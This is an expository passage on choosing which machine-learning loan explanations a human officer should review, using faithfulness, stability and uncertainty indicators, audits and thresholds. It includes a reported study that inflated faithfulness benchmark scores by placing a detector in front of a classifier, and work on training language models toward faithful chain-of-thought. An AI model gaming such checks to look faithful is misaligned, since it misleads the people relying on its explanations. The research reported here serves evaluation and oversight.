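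Language models have done better as judges of feature descriptions, where their predictions can be checked against the network's real activations. A judge of loan explanations could get a similar check on faithfulness if it could run the lender's model and remove features itself. The officer would still have to decide whether region is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan.

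## Choosing which cases an expert should review

None of these indicators can replace the loan officer's judgement, but an indicator is useful for triage if the hundred cases chosen with it are more worth her review than a hundred chosen at random.

### What a hundred reviews can find

Suppose the officer would object to 300 of the thousand explanations if she had time to read them all. A random hundred would contain about 30 of these bad explanations. To estimate how many an indicator would find, assume that its scores follow one bell curve for good explanations and another, equally wide, for bad ones. The AUROC then determines how many standard deviations apart the two centres are:

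distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lies. For an AUROC of 0.64, the distance between the centres of the good and bad explanations is 0.51 standard deviations. The cut-off that flags 100 cases is 1.47 standard deviations from the centre of the good explanations, on the side of the bad ones. It flags 7.1% of the 700 good explanations and 16.8% of the 300 bad ones, or about 50 of each.

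| AUROC | Bad explanations among the 100 reviewed | Bad explanations nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 30 | 270 |
| 0.55 | 37 | 263 |
| 0.64 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 232 |
| 0.90 | 93 | 207 |

REX reached 0.64 on the football ratings. An indicator with a correlation of 0.3 with the officer's ratings would also find about 50 bad explanations, if both follow bell curves and the worst 30% of ratings count as bad. The better correlations for stability and for counterfactual metrics are about this size, although some may reflect differences between methods or datasets. An indicator far too weak to replace an expert could therefore find two thirds more bad explanations than random choice.

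The gain is less impressive when bad explanations are rare. If only 50 of the thousand were bad, an officer who chose 100 to review using a measure with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 10 bad ones, compared with about 5 if the officer chose at random. The other 90 reviews would still go to good explanations.

### Computing and combining the indicators

The software should start with the checks that don't need a person. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports that researchers at a seminar on evaluating explanations recommended the same order for experiments, checking that an explanation is faithful and stable before asking anyone to rate it.

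Indicators use different units, and a high score is suspicious on some while a low score is suspicious on others, so the software first has to put them on one scale. It can replace each score with a percentile among recent cases, where 100 is the most suspicious. According to Shanklin and colleagues, faithfulness measures differ in which inputs they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they aggregate the results. A lender that records these choices for each measure can avoid counting nearly the same test twice.

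Averaging a case's percentiles can hide a serious failure. Suppose one applicant's explanation is at the 98th percentile for instability, the 40th for unfaithfulness and the 30th for implausibility, and another's is at the 60th for all three. The averages are 56 and 60, so the expert would review the unremarkable explanation before the very unstable one. Ranking each case by its worst percentile reverses the order.

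Using the worst percentile also flags more cases. If three unrelated indicators each flag 10% of cases, together they flag 27%. If the expert can review only 100 of the thousand cases, each indicator can flag only about 35.

Once the officer has rated enough explanations, a regression can estimate how much weight to give each indicator. The separate values are still worth keeping, because different failures need different responses.

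### Matching the response to the failure

Many flagged explanations don't need the officer's attention straight away.

| What the software finds | Next step | When the officer gets involved |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation changes when the explainer runs again | Draw more samples or use a better explainer | If the explanation stays unstable |
| The explanation changes under tiny input changes or retraining | Check whether the model's output or reasons change too | If the decision itself looks fragile |
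| The explanation fails a faithfulness test | Withhold it and try another method | If no method passes |
| The explanation is stable and faithful but looks implausible | Send the case to the officer | Immediately, to examine the model's reason |

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) automate the response to an unreliable explainer. They start with a fast explainer, a network that learns to predict SHAP scores in one step instead of running the model many times. To find its poor explanations, they either train 20 copies with different random seeds and measure how much the copies' scores vary, or train another network to predict the fast explainer's error.

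Cases above a cut-off get a slower explanation, which the method blends with the fast one:

final score = λ × fast score + (1 − λ) × slow score

If the fast explainer gives income a score of 1.4, the slow one gives it 2.2 and λ is 0.25, the final score is 2.0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues choose λ separately for groups of cases with similar uncertainty. Blending helps because the slow explanation also comes from a limited sample, so its errors and the fast explainer's can partly cancel.

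The fast explainer's results were compared with SHAP scores from a very large number of model runs. On a dataset about people's incomes, its mean squared error was 0.014 overall but below 0.003 for the half of cases that looked most reliable. On restaurant and shop reviews, the figures were 0.11 and 0.07. Disagreement between explainers can therefore show where more computation is worthwhile. Nobody rated the explanations, so the results don't show whether people would have objected to the ones that looked least reliable.

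After a rerun, the software should test faithfulness again, since extra samples can make an explanation stable even when it is wrong. When an explanation is withheld, the lender may still have to give the applicant a reason. Someone must then either find a sound explanation or decide the application without the model.

Stability and faithfulness scores do not use the feature names, so the last row of the table needs an indicator that reflects what the features mean, such as a rejector trained on the officer's ratings or a list of criteria she has approved.

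### Setting the threshold

If all thousand cases are available at once, the software can sort them and send the officer the hundred with the highest scores. If applications arrive one at a time, it needs a cut-off score set in advance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set theirs using a separate set of past cases. For a budget of 10%, the cut-off would be the score that 10% of those past cases exceeded.

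A budget says nothing about whether the hundredth review is worth the officer's time. Under the bell-curve assumptions, with an AUROC of 0.64 and 300 bad explanations, the last case within the budget has a 44% chance of being bad. If a review always catches and fixes the problem, it is worthwhile when

chance of a bad explanation > cost of a review / cost of missing a bad explanation

If missing a bad explanation costs twice as much as a review, a case is worth reviewing only when the chance that its explanation is bad exceeds 50%, and only about 42 cases qualify. If it costs five times as much, the threshold falls to 20%, and about 825 cases qualify. Raising the threshold to fit a hundred reviews would then leave out cases worth reviewing, so the lender would need more reviewers, or a better model or explainer.

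A bad explanation also does more harm in some cases than in others. A misleading reason for a refusal may stop an applicant from correcting an error in her file, whereas a misleading reason for an approval might do little harm. The software can rank cases by the chance of a bad explanation multiplied by the harm it would do. Estimating that chance requires a record of past reviews, showing how often explanations with similar scores turned out to be bad.

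### Recording verdicts

For each case, the officer should record separately whether she disagrees with the decision, whether the explanation looks wrong, and which feature is the problem, because a single "bad" label would not distinguish between these. The record should also include the faithfulness score, since she can't judge faithfulness by reading the explanation.

The officer should give her verdict before seeing the explanation's score. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) cites a study in which showing people quality scores for explanations influenced whether they thought the predictions were correct. If the scores influence the officer's verdicts too, the verdicts will seem to confirm the scores. A second officer could independently rate some of the same cases to show how much agreement any indicator could reach.

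Loan outcomes can't replace experts' verdicts on explanations. Stumpf and colleagues point out that a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even when a loan is repaid, that is little evidence of whether the explanation was right.

### Auditing the unflagged cases

An officer who reviews only flagged cases learns almost nothing about the 900 unflagged ones, so she should also review some of those, chosen at random.

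Suppose she uses 20 of her 100 reviews to audit randomly chosen cases. With an AUROC of 0.64, the 80 highest-ranked cases contain about 41 bad explanations and the 20 random ones about 6, for a total of 47 instead of 50. The loss is small because the indicator is weak. With an AUROC of 0.9, the audit would reduce the total from 93 to about 80.

The 20 audited cases come from 920 unflagged ones, so each represents 46. If 6 of the 20 have bad explanations, the lender can estimate that the whole batch contains 41 + 6 × 46 = 317 bad explanations, close to the true 300. But one audit is imprecise, and with this result the 95% interval for the share of bad explanations among unflagged cases runs from about 15% to 52%. Ten such audits with the same result would narrow it to about 24% to 37%.

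Audits are also the only way to find a kind of failure that no indicator detects. If 5% of unflagged explanations share a fault, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty explanation, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

The lender also needs the audited cases when it updates the rule, because a scorer trained only on flagged cases would learn only from those the old rule flagged as suspicious. To correct for this, the lender can give each audited case a weight of 46 in training and each flagged case a weight of 1, since flagged cases were certain to be reviewed. With a weight as large as 46, a few unusual verdicts can have a lot of influence, so it is better to combine several batches before updating the rule.

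Comparing flagged explanations with audited ones shows whether the queue still works. In the example, 51% of the flagged explanations are bad and 28% of the audited ones are. If the two percentages converge over several batches, the queue has become no better than choosing cases at random.

Changes in the number of flagged cases are harder to interpret. If a recession shifted all the scores towards the suspicious end by half a standard deviation, a cut-off meant to flag 100 cases would flag about 217. The increase could mean that the explanations are worse or only that the applicants are different. If the lender instead always sent the 100 most suspicious cases for review, the number would stay the same and hide the shift, so the lender should also track the scores.

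Stumpf and colleagues observe that audits can happen on a regular schedule or only after something has gone wrong. The people affected often don't know that anything went wrong, so a lender has good reason not to wait for complaints.

### Using the model's uncertainty

The indicators described so far need at least one explanation, and often many, to score a case. A model's uncertainty can be estimated before any explanation is generated. One kind, *epistemic uncertainty*, comes from training on too little relevant data, and software often estimates it by comparing several versions of a model.

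Suppose a lender's model averages the outputs of many decision trees and gives each of two applicants a probability of 0.5. Every tree outputs 0.5 for the first applicant, while half the trees output 0.95 and half output 0.05 for the second. The final prediction is equally uncertain in both cases, but the variance of the trees' outputs is 0 for the first applicant and about 0.20 for the second.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use this kind of variance to decide how to explain a case. If the variance is below a threshold, the software produces an ordinary explanation; otherwise it either uses a slower, more thorough method or defers the explanation. Neural networks don't contain separate trees, so the researchers run the network 50 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. For models that provide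 no quick estimate of uncertainty, they train a random forest on the same data and use its uncertainty.

Deferral saves computation. If estimating uncertainty takes m runs of the model, an explanation takes d runs, and the software defers a share ν of cases, then

relative cost = m/d + (1 − ν)

If estimating uncertainty takes 50 runs per case, a LIME explanation takes 5,000, and half the cases are deferred, the total is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the runs needed to explain every case. The formula leaves out the work of anyone who handles the deferred cases.

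### What the gating experiments measured

The paper's main result is a strong negative correlation between epistemic uncertainty and explanation stability. Mikriukov and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs of four tabular datasets. At each noise level, they averaged uncertainty and explanation stability over up to 100 cases, then correlated the averages across levels. The correlation was below −0.6 in nearly every setting. In a similar test on photographs of tomato leaves, it was −1.0.

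These correlations don't show that uncertainty can pick out individual cases. If extra noise raised every case's uncertainty equally and lowered every explanation's stability equally, the correlation would be −1, but uncertainty would be useless for choosing between cases.

Another experiment compared cases with low, medium and high uncertainty, using 50 at each level from three of the datasets. When the researchers added small amounts of noise, SHAP's feature rankings changed a little more for medium-uncertainty cases than for low-uncertainty ones, and much more for high-uncertainty ones.

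They then tested the gate on noisy copies of 500 cases per dataset. They counted an explanation as stable if Kendall's tau between its feature ranking and the ranking for the clean input was at least 0.7. Deferring the most uncertain half raised the share of stable explanations among the rest from about 64.5% to 73.5% on the Wine data, from about 81% to 99.6% on Dry Bean, and from about 88% to 100% on Rice.

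For a review queue, the composition of the deferred group matters more. The published figures imply the following for every 1,000 cases.

| Dataset | Unstable explanations | In a random 100 | In the 100 most uncertain | In the 500 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 355 | 36 | 38 | 223 |
| Dry Bean | 189 | 19 | 90 | 187 |
| Rice | 123 | 12 | 67 | 123 |

If experts could review only 100 cases, selecting them by uncertainty would be an excellent way to find unstable explanations on Dry Bean but almost useless on Wine. Even on Dry Bean, sending half the cases to experts would give them 313 stable explanations to review along with the 187 unstable ones.

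Before collecting any ratings, a lender could get some idea of which result to expect by dividing the standard deviation of the uncertainty by its mean, as Mikriukov and colleagues do. A low ratio means that nearly every case is about equally uncertain, so uncertainty can't separate them well. For the random forests in this test, the ratio was 0.50 on Wine, 1.57 on Dry Bean and 1.44 on Rice. Three datasets are too few to establish a cut-off.

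The effect of deferral also depends on the model and explainer. With a neural network and LIME on the Wine dataset, deferring the most uncertain half of cases slightly lowered the average tau, from 0.747 to 0.725.

The results in the table may also be too favourable, because the test pooled ten noise levels. Heavily altered copies tend to have both higher uncertainty and less stable explanations, so some of the success may come from detecting the noise. The officer's applications would not normally contain deliberately added noise.

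### Does uncertainty also reveal unfaithful explanations?

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low. When they removed the features that SHAP ranked highest, the log-odds changed more for low-uncertainty cases than for high-uncertainty ones. But low-uncertainty cases often have extreme predictions, whose log-odds have further to move, so a larger change need not mean a more faithful explanation.

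They also added random, meaningless features to the data and retrained the models. In explanations of uncertain cases, these features made up a larger share of the total score. This is a good reason to distrust those predictions, but the explanations could still be faithful, since a model with little relevant data may have relied on noise.

Nobody rated the explanations in any of these experiments. The closest evidence is the football study by Stradiotti and colleagues, who tried rejecting the shots least like the training data. Unfamiliarity is a rough sign of epistemic uncertainty, but this rule had an AUROC of 0.39, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so people tended to rate the explanations of unfamiliar shots slightly better.

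A model that decides loans by region could have plenty of data for every region, so its uncertainty would be low and its explanations would pass the gate. Mikriukov and colleagues warn that the threshold must be set separately for each dataset, and that a substitute random forest may not be uncertain about the same cases as the model it stands in for.

### Choosing the type of explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the data, as when applicants with nearly identical records have different outcomes. One way to separate the two kinds uses entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a certain answer:

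total = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric = average entropy of the separate predictions

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Two applicants who both have an average predicted probability of 0.5 each have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. If every tree predicts 0.5 for the first applicant, all of that uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the trees predict 0.95 for the second applicant and half predict 0.05, 0.29 bits are aleatoric and 0.71 bits are epistemic.

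Zhu and colleagues reject the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. Otherwise, they show a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and SHAP scores if it is low. An applicant in a region of high aleatoric uncertainty is probably close to someone with the opposite outcome, so a small change might change the decision. SHAP scores there, however, may differ a lot between similar applicants.

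In tests on ten tabular datasets, higher aleatoric uncertainty usually went with closer counterfactuals. Rank correlations between uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 for one method of estimating uncertainty, but from −0.69 to 0.30 for the entropy method. Each counterfactual was the nearest training case of another class, so an uncertainty estimate based on nearby cases is almost bound to have some relationship with that distance.

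The results for SHAP were weaker. Zhu and colleagues correlated aleatoric uncertainty with the Lipschitz ratio, before and after removing the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. After the removal, the average correlation over the ten datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.43 with one uncertainty estimate but fell from 0.32 to 0.27 with the entropy method. A lender would therefore need to test its own uncertainty estimate before adopting this rule.

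The evidence for rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high consists mainly of individual examples, including an unrecognisable handwritten digit whose counterfactual made no sense. Zhu and colleagues did not collect ratings, so they can't say how many acceptable explanations the rule would also reject.

### When developers aim for the indicator

A lender that rewards its developers for good faithfulness scores may get better scores without better explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this can happen with comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's output drops when the words an explanation highlights are removed.

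One study trained a detector to recognise whether a text had words missing, and put it in front of a classifier of film reviews. Complete reviews went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. If the detector found that the highlighted words were missing, the system set the probability of the original answer to 0. This raised the comprehensiveness score of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the detector.

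This was deliberate, but developers can weaken an indicator without cheating, as Schuff and colleagues suspect happened on the question-answering leaderboard. The lender should therefore recheck the indicator against the officer's verdicts whenever the model or explainer changes.

Optimising for an indicator can also bring real improvements. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or a user's opinion into questions. They rewarded a language model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions from a dataset not used in training.

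The researchers checked whether two tricks, writing very short explanations and copying large parts of the prompt, accounted for the gains, and concluded that neither did. But the models improved much less on the kind of insertion they had not trained on. Someone who tested them only with the familiar kind would overestimate how openly they explain other influences.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three language models to score better on several faithfulness tests, one test at a time. Four of the tests used Lanham and colleagues' methods of corrupting the written reasoning. Training for one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the four tests measured the same thing, training for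 one should have improved the others far more often.

Another test removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. This was a safer test to train towards, because doing so also improved scores on other kinds of test in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Sun and colleagues warn that a gain on a single measure can be misleading. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one measure out of development and use it only for checking.

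### What practitioners do

Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, six of whom had evaluated explanations directly. All nine said automatic scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations or similar text. The five who worked in industry said these scores were almost always the default because collecting human ratings takes too long.

One of the nine interviewees said "we do not inspect every example" and called the usual sampling unsatisfactory. One suggestion from the interviews was to use low scores to help choose which examples to inspect. A professor described collecting human labels for a small subset of examples and comparing them with the automatic scores, which is close to the calibration the loan officer's queue needs. Several interviewees found the scores hard to interpret.

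The researchers then built ExCritique, a tool for exploring written explanations of a model's answers about images. It shows separate scores for whether the image supports the explanation's claims, whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and whether it mentions the relevant objects. Users can filter by any combination of scores and see how the software calculated them.

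Sixteen people with machine-learning experience, mostly doctoral students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like interface. They flagged possible problems in an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47. The researchers did not verify the problems, which could be faults in either the explanations or the scores. Both interfaces showed all three scores, so the experiment tested ExCritique's filters and charts, not whether the scores help people find bad explanations.

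Two of the examples show why a reviewer needs to see more than a score. In one, the model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, but its explanation got the highest score for mentioning relevant objects because it named both animals. In the other, the model gave the wrong colour for a shirt, and all three scores were close to zero. One of them was low partly because the software had hidden the colour words before calculating it, which left very little evidence to assess.

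None of these studies used an indicator to choose which explanations working experts would review and then counted the problems the experts found. A lender could run such a trial quite easily by mixing cases from the top of the queue with random ones, hiding from the officer which were which, and comparing how many explanations she rejected in each group. If the true rejection rates were 50% and 30%, as in the example with an AUROC of 0.64, about 93 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
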